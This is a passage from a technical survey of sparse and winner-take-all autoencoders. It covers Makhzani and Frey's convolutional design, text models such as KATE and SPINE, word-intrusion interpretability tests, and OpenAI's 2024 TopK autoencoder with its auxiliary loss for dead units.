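| k-sparse autoencoder | 1.35% |
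| Stacked denoising autoencoder, three layers | 1.28% |
| Winner-take-all autoencoder, 2,000 units at 5% | 1.20% |
| Stacked winner-take-all autoencoder, 5% then 2% | 1.11% |
| Deep Boltzmann machine | 0.95% |
| Restricted Boltzmann machine | 1.60% |
| Winner-take-all restricted Boltzmann machine, 30% | 1.38% |

For the stacked version, Makhzani and Frey trained one autoencoder, froze it, and trained a second on its features. The stacked version misclassified only nine fewer images out of 10,000, which could easily be chance.

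The single-layer network made 15 fewer errors than the k-sparse autoencoder, a difference that is also within the range of chance. The selection rule wasn't the only difference between the networks. The k-sparse autoencoder had 1,000 units, half as many, so one with 2,000 units would have made a fairer comparison. Its 1.35% error also matches the 2013 result, which came from logistic regression and not a support vector machine. Such details can matter as much as the selection rule. The error reported for an ordinary restricted Boltzmann machine fell from 1.81% in the 2013 paper to 1.60% in this one, a larger change than the difference between the two sparse autoencoders.

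Makhzani and Frey are more confident in their own comparison. They write that the k-sparse autoencoder needs a schedule to avoid dead atoms and the winner-take-all autoencoder does not, and that they can therefore train larger networks and classify better. The claim about the schedule follows from the design, apart from the ReLU gap. The fully connected results do not support the claim about size, because the largest fully connected winner-take-all network in the paper has 2,000 units and the k-sparse autoencoder for NORB had 4,000. The paper reports no fully connected results on NORB.

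The deep Boltzmann machine, a probabilistic network with several hidden layers, did better than either winner-take-all autoencoder. But its 0.95% came after fine-tuning, while the winner-take-all features stayed fixed, so the difference doesn't show that the Boltzmann machine's unsupervised features were better.

Makhzani and Frey also applied the lifetime rule to a restricted Boltzmann machine, whose hidden units are either on or off. For each image, the network calculates each unit's probability of being on and then draws its state at random. In the phase of training that uses real images, the modified version keeps the largest k percent of each unit's probabilities across the batch and sets the rest to zero before drawing the states. Makhzani and Frey recommend a milder rate for this network, such as 30%, because the on-or-off states already limit how much information the units can carry.

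The modified network learned longer strokes and reduced the error from 1.60% to 1.38%. This comes closer to isolating the rule's effect than the comparison of autoencoders does, because it compares the same kind of network with and without the rule. But the difference of 22 images is only about 1.3 times the standard deviation expected from chance, and the paper does not give the number of units used to obtain either error rate.

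## The convolutional winner-take-all autoencoder with spatial sparsity

A fully connected unit learns a pattern at one position in the image. When Makhzani and Frey trained their fully connected network on photographs of faces, it used separate units for the same mouths, noses and glasses at slightly different positions. Their convolutional network learns each pattern once and records where it occurs. To make this work, they added a second kind of competition, between positions in an image.

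### Filters and feature maps

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and computes the weighted sum of the pixels under it at each position. The resulting grid of sums is the filter's feature map. *Supervised Hebbian Class Networks* (2026) gives the example of a 3 × 3 filter that moves one pixel at a time over a 32 × 32 image, which yields a 30 × 30 map. Makhzani and Frey surround the image with zeros so that the map is as large as the image.

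For each activation in a filter's map, the decoder adds a copy of that filter's atom to the reconstruction, placed at the activation's position and scaled by its value. The atom only has to represent a shape, because the map gives the location. A 7 × 7 filter for greyscale images has 49 weights, compared with 784 for a fully connected unit for MNIST.

### Shifted copies and copied pixels

Researchers often learned convolutional filters by training a feature learner on random image patches, then sliding the learned filters over whole images. Because an edge can fall anywhere within a patch, this method can learn shifted copies of the same filter. Makhzani and Frey trained a fully connected winner-take-all autoencoder with 256 units on 11 × 11 patches from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and it learned the same horizontal edge at several heights. Smaller patches reduce this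 duplication but leave less room for patterns, while larger patches need even more copies.

Training a convolutional autoencoder on whole images removes the need for shifted copies, but it also lets the network copy its input. A filter with a weight of 1 in the centre and 0 everywhere else reproduces the image in its feature map, and an atom of the same form copies the map to the output, so the reconstruction is perfect even though the filter has learned nothing.

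Denoising and dropout did not prevent this. Makhzani and Frey trained a convolutional autoencoder with 16 filters on Street View House Numbers (SVHN), a set of photographed digits, while randomly deleting 20% of the input pixels and 50% of the hidden units. All 16 filters still copied single pixels. The hidden layer then holds 16 copies of every pixel, and the chance that dropout removes all the copies of a given pixel is one in 65,536.

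### Two rounds of competition

The convolutional winner-take-all autoencoder selects activations in two steps during training:

1. In each feature map, keep the largest activation and set the others to zero. Makhzani and Frey call this spatial sparsity.
2. For each filter, compare the winners from all the images in the mini-batch, keep the largest k percent, and set the rest to zero. This is the lifetime rule of the fully connected network.

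The reconstruction and the weight update then work as before.

Suppose there are two filters, and their maps for one image have just four positions:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Map 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 0 |

The spatial rule keeps the 9 in map 1 and the 6 in map 2. Suppose this image is the first in a batch of four, and the winners across the batch are 9, 3, 7 and 2 for filter 1 and 6, 8, 1 and 4 for filter 2. A lifetime rate of 50% keeps the two largest winners for each filter, which are the 9 and 7 for filter 1 and the 8 and 6 for filter 2. The first image then has two active units, the second and third have one each, and the fourth has none.

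In a layer of realistic size, with 128 maps of 28 × 28 positions, an image produces 100,352 activations, and the spatial rule keeps 128 of them. With a batch of 100 images and a lifetime rate of 5%, each filter then keeps five of its 100 winners. This leaves 640 activations across the batch, an average of 6.4 per image.

The autoencoder cannot reconstruct an image by copying individual pixels under these conditions. If each of 16 maps has one active position, 16 single-pixel atoms can restore only 16 of the 1,024 pixels in an SVHN image. An 11 × 11 atom can reconstruct up to 121 pixels, so training favours atoms that cover a larger, recurring pattern.

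Spatial sparsity alone makes every filter contribute to every image. Makhzani and Frey obtained local filters this way, since only a small, common fragment is useful in every image. Adding the lifetime rule produced rarer features that gave better classification. In a network with 64 filters trained on MNIST, a lifetime sparsity rate of 20% worked well, while 5% gave features that were too specialized to divide a digit into parts. On average, 12.8 units are active per image at the 20% rate and 3.2 at the 5% rate. At the 5% rate, about one image in 27 would have no active units even if the filters activated independently.

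Because each feature map keeps only one winner, a filter can't be used twice in the same image. The two sides of a 0, for example, are similar upright strokes, but one filter can reconstruct only one of them. A second filter has to learn nearly the same stroke to reconstruct the other, which brings back some of the duplication that convolution was supposed to remove.

The rule resembles maxout, an activation function for supervised networks, but maxout compares different maps at the same position, while the winner-take-all rule compares positions within one map, and then images. In the example, maxout would output a single map with a value at every position (3, 9, 6 and 1), and the next layer would apply the same weights to a value whichever map it came from. The winner-take-all rule keeps each winning value in its original map and position, so the decoder can put the right atom in the right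 place.

### Encoder, stacking and large images

The encoder usually has several layers with small filters, such as 5 × 5, while the linear decoder has larger ones, such as 11 × 11. On SVHN, a stack of layers with 3 × 3 filters classified significantly better than one layer with 7 × 7 filters. Makhzani and Frey think the deeper encoder helps because it adds nonlinear steps and has to build large patterns out of small ones. Tied weights had helped their fully connected networks but made the convolutional ones generalize worse. They suggest that tying the weights constrained the network too much when combined with the two sparsity rules.

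Deconvolutional networks, an earlier method for convolutional sparse coding, had no encoder and ran an iterative search for the feature maps of every image. Convolutional predictive sparse decomposition, also earlier, trained an encoder separately to predict the codes. Makhzani and Frey trained the encoder and decoder together by ordinary backpropagation, which they described as much faster and easier to implement.

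After training, "Winner-Take-All Autoencoders" turns off both sparsity rules. It applies max-pooling to the resulting maps, which replaces each small region with its largest value, and passes the pooled maps to a linear support vector machine. For the stacked version, it trains a second autoencoder on the pooled maps as if they were images.

The features used for classification are therefore far less sparse than the training rule would allow. On MNIST, the first network had 128 filters of 7 × 7, and pooling reduced its maps to 10 × 10, or 12,800 values per image. The second had 2,048 filters, and its pooled maps contained 51,200 values, about 65 times the number of pixels in the image. The severe sparsity constraint shaped the filters, but the classifier's input was not limited to six or seven active units.

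For ImageNet, Makhzani and Frey trained 64 filters of 11 × 11 pixels on 48 × 48 patches. The learned filters can then slide over full 224 × 224 images in steps of four pixels, which after pooling gives 64 maps of 27 × 27 for training the next layer. They present the patches as a way to train efficiently, but the spatial rule also limits the size of training images. Since each filter keeps only one winner per image, 64 filters can cover at most 7,744 pixels, which is more than three times the area of a patch but only 15% of the full image.

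With the lifetime rule, the ImageNet filters included detectors for corners, circles and blobs. The paper's abstract includes ImageNet and the Toronto Face dataset in its list of datasets from which the method learns deep representations with competitive classification performance, but for these two the paper shows only pictures of the filters and no classification results.

### Results on handwritten digits

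On MNIST with all 60,000 labels, convolution nearly halved the error rate, from 1.20% for the single-layer fully connected network to 0.64% for a single convolutional layer with 128 maps. The stacked version reached 0.48%. This was better than a deconvolutional network (0.84%) and a convolutional deep belief network (0.82%), but slightly worse than a scattering network (0.43%), which uses fixed mathematical filters, and a convolutional kernel network (0.39%).

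Makhzani and Frey also tested the stacked network with fewer labels for the classifier, using the same number for each digit. They still trained the autoencoders on all 60,000 images.

| Labels | Supervised convolutional network | Convolutional kernel network | Scattering network | Winner-take-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 7.18% | 4.15% | 4.70% | 3.47% |
| 1,000 | 3.21% | 2.05% | 2.30% | 1.92% |
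| 2,000 | 2.53% | 1.51% | 1.30% | 1.45% |
| 5,000 | 1.52% | 1.21% | 1.03% | 1.07% |
| 10,000 | 0.85% | 0.88% | 0.88% | 0.91% |
| 60,000 | 0.53% | 0.39% | 0.43% | 0.48% |

With 300 labels, the winner-take-all network made fewer than half as many errors as the supervised one. Much of this advantage may come from the unlabelled images, which the supervised network didn't use. The kernel and scattering networks are stronger competitors. At 300 labels, the winner-take-all network misclassified 68 fewer test images than the kernel network. That is about 2.5 times the standard deviation expected from chance, although the choice of which images to label adds further uncertainty. The scattering network made fewer errors than the winner-take-all network from 2,000 labels on, and all three of the other networks did at 10,000. But from 1,000 labels upwards, every difference from the kernel and scattering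 networks is within two standard deviations, so the table is evidence of an advantage only when labels are very scarce.

### Results on photographs

SVHN has about 600,000 training images and 26,000 test images. A single winner-take-all layer with 256 maps, trained with spatial sparsity, classified 88.5% of the test images correctly, compared with 90.6% for a convolutional version of k-means. Adding a second layer with 1,024 maps raised the accuracy to 93.1%, above k-means but below the 97.5% of a supervised maxout network.

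The stacked network reached 76.2% accuracy on SVHN with only 1,000 labels, compared with 63.9% for a deep variational autoencoder, which learns a probability distribution over its codes. The variational autoencoder was not convolutional, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from the winner-take-all rule and how much from convolution.

The CIFAR-10 results show more clearly when the method helps:

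| Method | Maps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| k-means, one layer | 64 | 62.3% |
| Winner-take-all, one layer | 64 | 68.9% |
| k-means, one layer | 256 | 70.2% |
| Winner-take-all, one layer | 256 | 72.3% |
| k-means, one layer | 4,000 | 79.6% |
| Winner-take-all, two layers | 256 and 1,024 | 77.9% |
| Winner-take-all, three layers | 256, 1,024 and 4,096 | 80.1% |
| k-means, three layers | 1,600, 3,200 and 3,200 | 82.0% |
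| NOMP, averaged over seven models | 3,200, 6,400 and 6,400 | 82.9% |
| Supervised maxout network | | 88.3% |

The autoencoder's lead over k-means shrinks from 6.6 percentage points with 64 maps to 2.1 with 256. Makhzani and Frey attribute the lead to their dictionary's lack of shifted copies of the same filter. The shrinking gap fits this explanation, because duplicates matter less when there are many filters. One layer of k-means with 4,000 maps even beat the two-layer winner-take-all network.

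The best unsupervised competitor, NOMP, used a computationally intensive form of matching pursuit and averaged seven models. Makhzani and Frey used neither model averaging nor data augmentation, so their 80.1% is respectable for a simpler method. None of these comparisons includes a convolutional autoencoder with a different sparsity rule, so they show that the complete system learns useful features but not how much of its accuracy comes from competition between positions.

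### Spatial competition since 2024

Newer networks often make filters compete at each position, which applies the k-sparse rule to a feature map. The artificial hippocampus of 2019 already did this, although it started from the 2015 autoencoder. *Advancing the Biological Plausibility and Efficacy of Hebbian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) keeps only the strongest filter at each position, and *Supervised Hebbian Class Networks* keeps several in each group of filters. In the example with two maps, a single winner per position would leave all four positions active. Convolutional methods also still use lateral inhibition. *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* (2026) describes an iterative method for brain-inspired hardware in which correlated filters suppress one another.

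Sparse autoencoders trained on vision models mostly ignore position. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites both of Makhzani and Frey's designs but uses a ReLU autoencoder. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, sampled activations from ten positions in each training image and shuffled them, so the autoencoder had no information about which activations were neighbours.

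In some designs, positions compete for a shared budget of active units rather than for a single place in each map. *PEAK* (2026) applies BatchTopK to an image generator whose activations form a 16 × 16 grid, with an average of 32 active units per position, or 8,192 per image. Detailed areas received more active units than backgrounds. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the same rule to about 77,000 pixels of satellite-derived data at a time. In both, one unit can be active at many positions in the same image.

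The 2015 rule suits Makhzani and Frey's network better than an autoencoder trained on a vision model. In their network, one activation reconstructs an area of up to 121 pixels. In an autoencoder trained on a vision model, an active unit usually helps to reconstruct only the activation vector at its own position. If grass covers 50 positions, a unit for grass should be active at all 50. If it were allowed only one, other units would have to represent the grass at the other 49.

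Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, argue that such splitting already happens in ordinary autoencoders. These treat each patch of an image separately, so shuffling the patches does not change the loss, and nothing favours a unit that covers a whole object over one that covers scattered pieces of it. Their alternative, SPATIAL-SAE, divides the code for each patch into two parts. It estimates a smooth part from the neighbouring patches and uses a local part for whatever remains. For neighbouring patches i and j, with smooth codes s and local codes r, the training loss includes a term proportional to

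‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖² − ‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖²

so it falls when the smooth codes agree and when the local codes differ. A further penalty on the size of r stops the second term from growing without limit. The local part is a soft relative of spatial competition, while the smooth part does the opposite and encourages neighbours to share active units.

Mencattini and colleagues tested the method on activations from the vision model DINOv2. With a TopK rule, the score of the best unit for each labelled category rose from 57.5 to 65.4, where 100 equals a linear classifier trained on the labels. A measure of how consistently the code followed the regions in an image rose from 15.5 to 25.9. The smooth penalty encourages almost exactly what the second measure scores, so the first is stronger evidence. Reconstruction worsened, especially for fine detail. The ordinary autoencoder explained 0.11 more of the variance for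 patterns that change slowly across the image and 0.37 more for those that change quickly.

The modern method most similar to the 2015 rule is used in a supervised network. *SPARLING* (Gupta, Bastani and Solar-Lezama, 2023; published at a conference in 2026) gives each filter a threshold t, set so that only a chosen fraction of the filter's activations across all positions and images in a batch exceed it. The layer outputs ReLU(z − t), where z is the activation. Using one threshold per filter merges the two rounds of competition into one, so a filter may be active several times in one image and not at all in another. The threshold is a running average over batches, so the layer can also process a single image.

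In one test, the network received noisy 100 × 100 images with three to six digits arranged in a circle, and learned to output the digits in order. Ideally, its ten sparse maps would have had an average of 4.5 active positions out of 100,000. Gupta and colleagues found that the network got stuck if training started with so few, so they gradually lowered the fraction of active positions as accuracy improved, much as Makhzani and Frey had lowered k in 2013. Although the training labels didn't include the digits' positions, the maps located and distinguished the digits with average error rates below 10%. Allowing two or three times as many active positions often made the maps confuse different digits much more. *SPARLING* does not cite Makhzani and Frey, and its network learns from labels instead of reconstructing its input.

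In language models, a token's place in a text corresponds to a position in an image. Ayonrinde describes an autoencoder in which each unit keeps its largest activations across a batch of tokens, but the training procedure shuffles the tokens first. A unit's activation on one token therefore competes with its activations on tokens from unrelated texts, which makes this a form of lifetime sparsity rather than spatial sparsity.

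## Competing hidden units in models of words and documents, 2017 to 2019

Makhzani and Frey displayed their atoms as pictures but judged them mainly by classification error. With text, one can check a unit more directly by listing the words most strongly tied to it and asking whether they belong together. In 2017, two groups trained autoencoders on text with this check in mind. Their systems, KATE and SPINE, are both called k-sparse in some form, but only KATE selects winning units.

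### KATE: winners that absorb the losers

Chen and Zaki (2017), in *KATE*, trained an autoencoder on documents. They represented each document as a list of word counts on a log scale, with one entry for each of 2,000 to 5,000 words. Most entries are zero, but a few common words occur in many documents. They found that the units of an ordinary autoencoder all responded to mostly the same common words, which help reconstruct almost any document.

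KATE, short for "K-competitive Autoencoder for TExt", has one hidden layer with tied weights. Its activation function is tanh, so activations lie between −1 and 1. For each training document, the competition takes three steps:

1. Keep the k/2 largest positive activations and the k/2 most negative ones. If k is odd, the extra place goes to the positive side.
2. Add up the activations of the positive losers, multiply the sum by a constant α, and add the result to every positive winner. Do the same on the negative side.
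3. Set the losers to zero and reconstruct the document from the winners.

In Chen and Zaki's example, k is 2 and the activations are 0.8, 0.2, 0.1, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.6. The winners, 0.8 and −0.6, become 0.8 + 0.3α and −0.6 − 0.4α. With the default α of 6.26, these are 2.68 and −3.10, so most of each winner's final activation comes from the losers. Setting α to 2/k would make the total added to the k/2 winners of each sign equal the total removed from the losers of that sign. For k = 32, 2/k is 0.0625, so the default adds about 100 times what was removed.

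The transfer is meant to make units specialize, and it also addresses dead units. Every loser contributes to the winners' activations, so the error signal reaches the losers too, and Chen and Zaki argue that KATE therefore needs no schedule for k. But the signal is crude, because on a given document all the positive losers receive the same one from the winners, scaled only by the slope of their own tanh. This keeps them learning but doesn't direct any of them towards a part of the document that the winners have missed. With α = 0 the losers receive no signal, and Chen and Zaki regard the result as a regular k-sparse autoencoder.

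KATE reserves separate places for positive and negative winners, so a weak activation can displace a strong one. With activations of 0.8, 0.7 and −0.1 and k = 2, it keeps 0.8 and −0.1. *AbsTopK* (2025) describes a language-model autoencoder that ranks activations by absolute value and would keep 0.8 and 0.7. This autoencoder also lets one unit represent two opposite concepts, and it did better than TopK in tests on four language models. But *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that it reconstructed activations worse than TopK in both a language model and a vision model, perhaps because of differences in training.

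### Topics and classification scores

Chen and Zaki tested the units on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of about 18,800 posts from 20 online discussion groups. They trained networks with 20 units and k = 6, and listed the ten words most strongly connected to each unit. In the ordinary autoencoder, the top three words for all 20 units were "line", "subject" and "organ", which are stems of field names in message headers. In the k-sparse autoencoder, the same three words and "white" still topped the lists for six units.

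KATE's lists were distinct. One contained "god", "christian", "jesu", "moral", "bibl" and "religion", but also "rutger" and "apr", which probably come from university addresses and dates. The nearest words to "weapon" in KATE's weights were "arm", "crime", "gun", "firearm" and "handgun". In the k-sparse autoencoder's weights, they were "qualiti", "challeng", "tire", "7u" and "learn".

To measure how distinct the units were, Chen and Zaki calculated the root mean square of the cosines of the angles between every pair of weight vectors. This value is 0 if all the vectors are orthogonal and 1 if they all lie along one line. Unlike coherence, it takes every pair into account. They then trained a simple classifier to identify a post's newsgroup from the activations of networks with 128 or 512 hidden units.

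| Method | Similarity of 20 units | Accuracy, 128 units | Accuracy, 512 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.976 | 8.4% | 51.6% |
| k-sparse autoencoder | 0.268 | 48.6% | 67.5% |
| LDA, a standard topic model | 0.249 | 65.7% | 68.5% |
| Variational autoencoder | | 72.4% | 74.7% |
| KATE without amplification | 0.154 | 71.1% | |
| KATE | 0.097 | 74.4% | 76.1% |

Amplification accounts for only about three points of KATE's accuracy. Without it, KATE was still more than 22 points ahead of the k-sparse autoencoder with 128 units. Replacing tanh with a sigmoid, whose outputs are all positive, reduced the accuracy to 56.8%. Much of the advantage may therefore come from allowing negative activations, but the experiments do not separate this from the other differences between the two networks. Chen and Zaki used their own implementation of the k-sparse autoencoder and turned off its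 sparsity at test time because this improved its results. KATE's competition also operates only during training, so the classifier received dense codes from both networks.

Results on other tasks were more mixed. KATE was the best of the 13 methods at predicting film ratings from reviews. The variational autoencoder was better than KATE at retrieving related posts, and a neural topic model called DocNADE was better at labelling Reuters news articles. The k-sparse autoencoder did slightly better than KATE on Wikipedia articles. KATE also took about two and a half times as long to train on 20 Newsgroups.

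### SPINE: sparsity from penalties

*SPINE* ("SParse Interpretable Neural Embeddings"; Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) works with word vectors, the lists of numbers that methods such as word2vec and GloVe learn from large collections of text. Words used in similar ways get similar vectors, but the individual numbers are hard to interpret. SPINE reconstructs vectors of 300 numbers from a layer of 1,000 units. Language-model autoencoders do much the same with a model's activations, but SPINE gives each word one fixed code, whatever the context, so the code for "remote" has active units for villages, mountainous terrain, and buttons and keyboards.

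Subramanian and colleagues trained on 15,000 common words and added random noise to the vectors, which the network had to remove. The activation function is a ReLU capped at 1. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus two penalties:

average sparsity loss = Σₕ max(0, ρₕ − 0.15)²

partial sparsity loss = the average over all words of Σₕ zₕ(1 − zₕ)

Here zₕ is the activation of unit h on one word and ρₕ is its average over all words. The average sparsity loss penalizes a unit only if its average activation exceeds 0.15. A unit that outputs 0.15 for every word avoids this penalty, but the partial sparsity loss adds 0.15 × 0.85, or about 0.13, for each of those activations. A unit that outputs 1 for three words in every 20 and 0 for the rest has the same average but adds nothing to either loss.

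SPINE has no top-k step. Subramanian and colleagues call it a variant of the "denoising k-sparse autoencoder", but they take the term from Andrew Ng's lecture notes on the average-activation penalty. They cite Makhzani and Frey's objection to that penalty and respond by adding a second penalty instead of a selection rule. The capped ReLU produces exact zeros but doesn't fix how many. A single word could fully activate all 1,000 units without incurring either penalty, provided that each unit's average stayed below 0.15. *Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Word Embeddings for Biomedical Domain* (2020) states that SPINE uses Makhzani and Frey's k-sparse autoencoders, even though it prints the loss with its penalties.

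The partial sparsity loss increased sparsity by 22% on GloVe vectors and 67% on word2vec vectors at similar reconstruction error. At the same error, an L1 penalty gave units that scored lower on an automatic measure of coherence. But the partial sparsity loss distorts activations by pushing values below 0.5 towards 0 and values above 0.5 towards 1. This suits features that are either present or absent better than features that come in degrees.

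### Finding the intruder

Subramanian and colleagues then tested whether the units made sense to people, using a word-intrusion test that Chang and colleagues had introduced in 2009 for topic models. Each question shows the four words with the highest values on a unit, mixed with one intruder that ranks in the bottom half for that unit but in the top tenth for some other unit. If the four words share a theme, the intruder should be easy to find. Someone guessing at random would pick it 20% of the time.

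The test covered 300 units or dimensions for each of six sets of vectors. Three crowd workers answered each question, for a total of 5,400 answers, and the majority choice counted. The main competitor was SPOWV, an earlier method that makes word vectors sparse by dictionary learning with an L1 penalty.

| Vectors | Intruder found | All three workers agreed |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, original | 23.0% | 22% |
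| GloVe with SPOWV | 28.2% | 21% |
| GloVe with SPINE | 68.4% | 47% |
| word2vec, original | 26.1% | 18% |
| word2vec with SPOWV | 41.8% | 28% |
| word2vec with SPINE | 74.8% | 48% |

The gaps between SPINE and SPOWV, 40 and 33 points, are far too large to be due to chance. The original GloVe dimensions scored little better than guessing. Yet all three workers agreed on 22% of the GloVe questions, compared with 4% expected from independent guesses, so they often picked the same wrong word as the intruder.

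Part of SPINE's advantage over SPOWV may come from how each method was tuned. Subramanian and colleagues chose SPINE's settings to maximize an automatic measure of coherence that correlates with human judgements, subject to a limit on reconstruction error. For SPOWV, they used the settings its developers recommended, which had been chosen for a word-similarity task. The test also uses only a unit's four strongest words, so a unit that responds more weakly to unrelated words can still pass.

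The more readable vectors were not consistently more useful. Across seven tasks and two kinds of starting vectors, SPINE beat the original vectors in nine of 14 comparisons and SPOWV in six. Using 2,000 or more units made them easier to interpret but severely reduced performance on the tasks, while using 500 made them harder to interpret. Subramanian and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, every word could have its own unit, which would be perfectly readable but of little use.

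### Boosting and minimum quotas

Two models from 2019 applied the top-k rule for other purposes. Ahmad and Scheinkman (2019), in *How Can We Be So Dense?*, worked at Numenta, a company that builds models inspired by the brain. They replaced the ReLU in supervised classifiers with a "k-winners" layer and made many of the weights zero as well. To keep a few units from dominating, they track d, the share of recent inputs on which each unit has won, and multiply its activation by

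b = exp(β(k/n − d))

before choosing the winners. Here n is the number of units and β sets the strength of this "boosting". With β = 1.5 and a target of 10%, a unit that never wins has b = 1.16, and one that always wins has b = 0.26. The neglected unit therefore wins if its activation is more than about 22% of the other's. The layer then passes on the winners' original activations without the boost.

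DeSieno's conscience mechanism of 1988 had the same goal but used an added bias, which affected only which unit learned. Boosting also changes which units are active. Unlike an added bias, boosting multiplies the activation, so if a unit that rarely wins has a negative activation, boosting makes it more negative and the unit even less likely to win.

Ahmad and Scheinkman wanted robustness to noise, so they tested MNIST classifiers at 11 noise levels, with up to half the pixels replaced by a near-white value. The sparse network classified 103,764 of 110,000 images correctly, compared with 97,040 for the best fully dense network, although the dense network was slightly better on clean images (99.31% against 99.09%). The sparse network also did better on noisy spoken commands. They did not report results without boosting or examine what individual units represented.

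The hippocampal model in *AHA! an 'Artificial Hippocampal Algorithm' for Episodic Machine Learning* learns to recognize a handwritten character after seeing it once. Its convolutional autoencoder has 121 filters and combines top-k selection with a minimum quota for each filter. One filter wins at each position during training, and four do afterwards. The filters learned straight and curved strokes. A separate layer of 225 untrained units keeps ten winners and temporarily inhibits units that have just won, so that even similar characters get different codes. On a 20-way test of matching characters drawn by different people, the autoencoder's features alone reached 71.6% accuracy, and adding the memory system raised this to 86.4%.

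### No line of descent to 2024

The reference lists do not support the view that these models were intermediate steps between the image autoencoders and the language-model autoencoders of 2024, although the models look that way.

| Paper | Cites the k-sparse paper | Cites the winner-take-all paper | Cites earlier work from 2017 to 2019 in this table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Zaki, 2017 | Yes | Yes | |
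| Subramanian and colleagues, 2017 | Yes | No | No |
| Ahmad and Scheinkman, 2019 | Yes | Yes | No |
| *AHA!*, 2019 | Yes | Yes | Ahmad and Scheinkman |
| Gao and colleagues, 2024 | Yes | No | No |
| Bussmann and colleagues, 2024 | Yes | No | No |

Both 2024 papers draw directly on the k-sparse autoencoder. Gao and colleagues begin their account of sparse autoencoders for language models with work from 2021, and they compare their remedy for dead units to a method from January 2024, not to KATE's transfer or Numenta's boosting. Researchers can absorb ideas without citing them, but none of the distinctive mechanisms of KATE, SPINE or the k-winners layer appears in the 2024 designs. The models of 2017 to 2019 are better described as separate branches from the same root. Some of those branches continued. *SCAT* (2020) describes another text autoencoder and compares its topics with KATE's, and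 Numenta's *Two Sparsities Are Better Than One* (2021) still cites both of Makhzani and Frey's papers, along with the k-winners-take-all network of Majani and colleagues.

The intrusion test connects more clearly to later work. Bussmann and colleagues did not directly assess whether people could interpret their units, but *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) adapts the test for TopK autoencoders and cites its use in SPINE. Because a language model's activations depend on context, this version shows five short passages with the relevant tokens highlighted, four that activate the unit and one that does not. The four come from the same tenth of the unit's activation range. That tenth can be a low one, so the test covers more than the strongest examples.

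The two researchers took the test themselves on 56 units from a small language model. They found the intruder 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the passages came from the top tenth. For about one unit in seven, they found it less than 30% of the time, which is close to guessing. The language model Claude Sonnet 3.5 found somewhat fewer intruders, but its scores for individual units had a correlation of 0.84 with the human scores. Researchers could therefore use a language model to test far more units than people could check.

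## OpenAI's TopK sparse autoencoder of 2024

In early 2024, the standard sparse autoencoder for language models had a ReLU encoder and an L1 penalty. Gao and colleagues wanted to train much larger autoencoders on the activations of GPT-4 and found this design hard to scale. The penalty shrank the activations, and each level of sparsity required its own search for the penalty weight λ. Larger autoencoders also had a larger share of dead units, which was 65% in Anthropic's 34-million-unit autoencoder.

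The top-k rule of 2013 solved the first two problems because it needs no penalty. It did not address dead units, so Gao and colleagues added separate remedies for them.

### The network and its training

The inputs come from the residual stream, the running list of activations that every layer of a language model reads and adds to. For a token with activations x, the autoencoder computes

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

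x̂ = W_dec z + b

and the main training loss is the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². The network subtracts the offset b before encoding and adds it back at the end. Training starts with b at the geometric median of a sample of the data. Gao and colleagues also tried a separate offset for the encoder, which made no difference to the final error.

The OpenAI researchers took GPT-4's activations from five sixths of the way through the network, where they expected many features that were not yet specialized for predicting the next token. For most experiments, they used smaller relatives of GPT-4 or GPT-2 Small, a much smaller model with 768-dimensional activations. They scaled each input vector to length one so that tokens with unusually large activations did not dominate the loss.

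The selection rule is the same as in 2013, but much of the training around it is different:

| | k-sparse autoencoder, 2013 | TopK autoencoder, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder weights | Tied throughout | Tied only at the start |
| Length of atoms | Free | Reset to one after every step |
| Number of winners in training | Starts high and falls to k | Always k |
| Other remedies for dead units | None | Tied start and auxiliary loss |
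| Largest dictionary | 4,000 atoms | 16 million atoms |

Because the encoder starts as the transpose of the decoder, each unit first responds to inputs that its own atom can help reconstruct. The two sets of weights then train separately. With an L1 penalty, an autoencoder can lower the penalty by lengthening its atoms and shrinking its activations, so the atoms are usually held to unit length. A TopK autoencoder has no L1 penalty, but Gao and colleagues found that unit-length atoms still reduced the error slightly.

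OpenAI trained its largest autoencoder on 40 billion tokens and split it across 512 processors or groups of processors. Sparsity reduced the computation required, in theory by a factor of up to six. Once the network has selected its k winners, the decoder uses only k atoms, and the gradients involve only the winners' weights. Only the encoder's forward pass must still compute every unit's activation.

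### Teaching dead units what the others miss

A unit that never ranks in the top k gets no error signal. The auxiliary loss, which Gao and colleagues call AuxK, gives dead units a task of their own:

1. Mark every unit that has not been active for 10 million tokens.
2. For each input, compute the main reconstruction and its error, e = x − x̂.
3. Take the 512 marked units with the largest activations on that input and add up their atoms, weighted by those activations, to get ê.
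4. Add ‖e − ê‖² to the main loss with a weight of 1/32.

The dead units therefore learn to reconstruct the part of the input that the winners missed. In the earlier example with k = 1 and the input (3, 1), the first atom won and left an error of (0, 1), and the losing atom (0.6, 0.8) didn't change. If the losing unit were dead, AuxK would compare its contribution, 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 2.08), with that error. Unlike KATE's signal to its losers, the gradient would then turn the atom towards (0, 1). It would also reduce the unit's activation on this input.

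AuxK adds only about 10% to training compute, because it reuses activations that the encoder has already computed. The results do not depend much on the exact number of units or the weight. Gao and colleagues describe the loss as similar to Anthropic's "ghost grads".

Gao and colleagues tested the remedies on autoencoders with about two million units and k = 32, trained on GPT-2 Small. An average unit would be active about 160 times in 10 million tokens, so a unit with no activations is far below average. Without any remedy, up to 90% of the units were dead. With the tied start, AuxK or both, the number of dead units spiked early and then generally fell during training. In the 16-million-unit autoencoder for GPT-4, 7% of the units, or over a million, were dead at the end of training, a far smaller share than in Anthropic's autoencoder.

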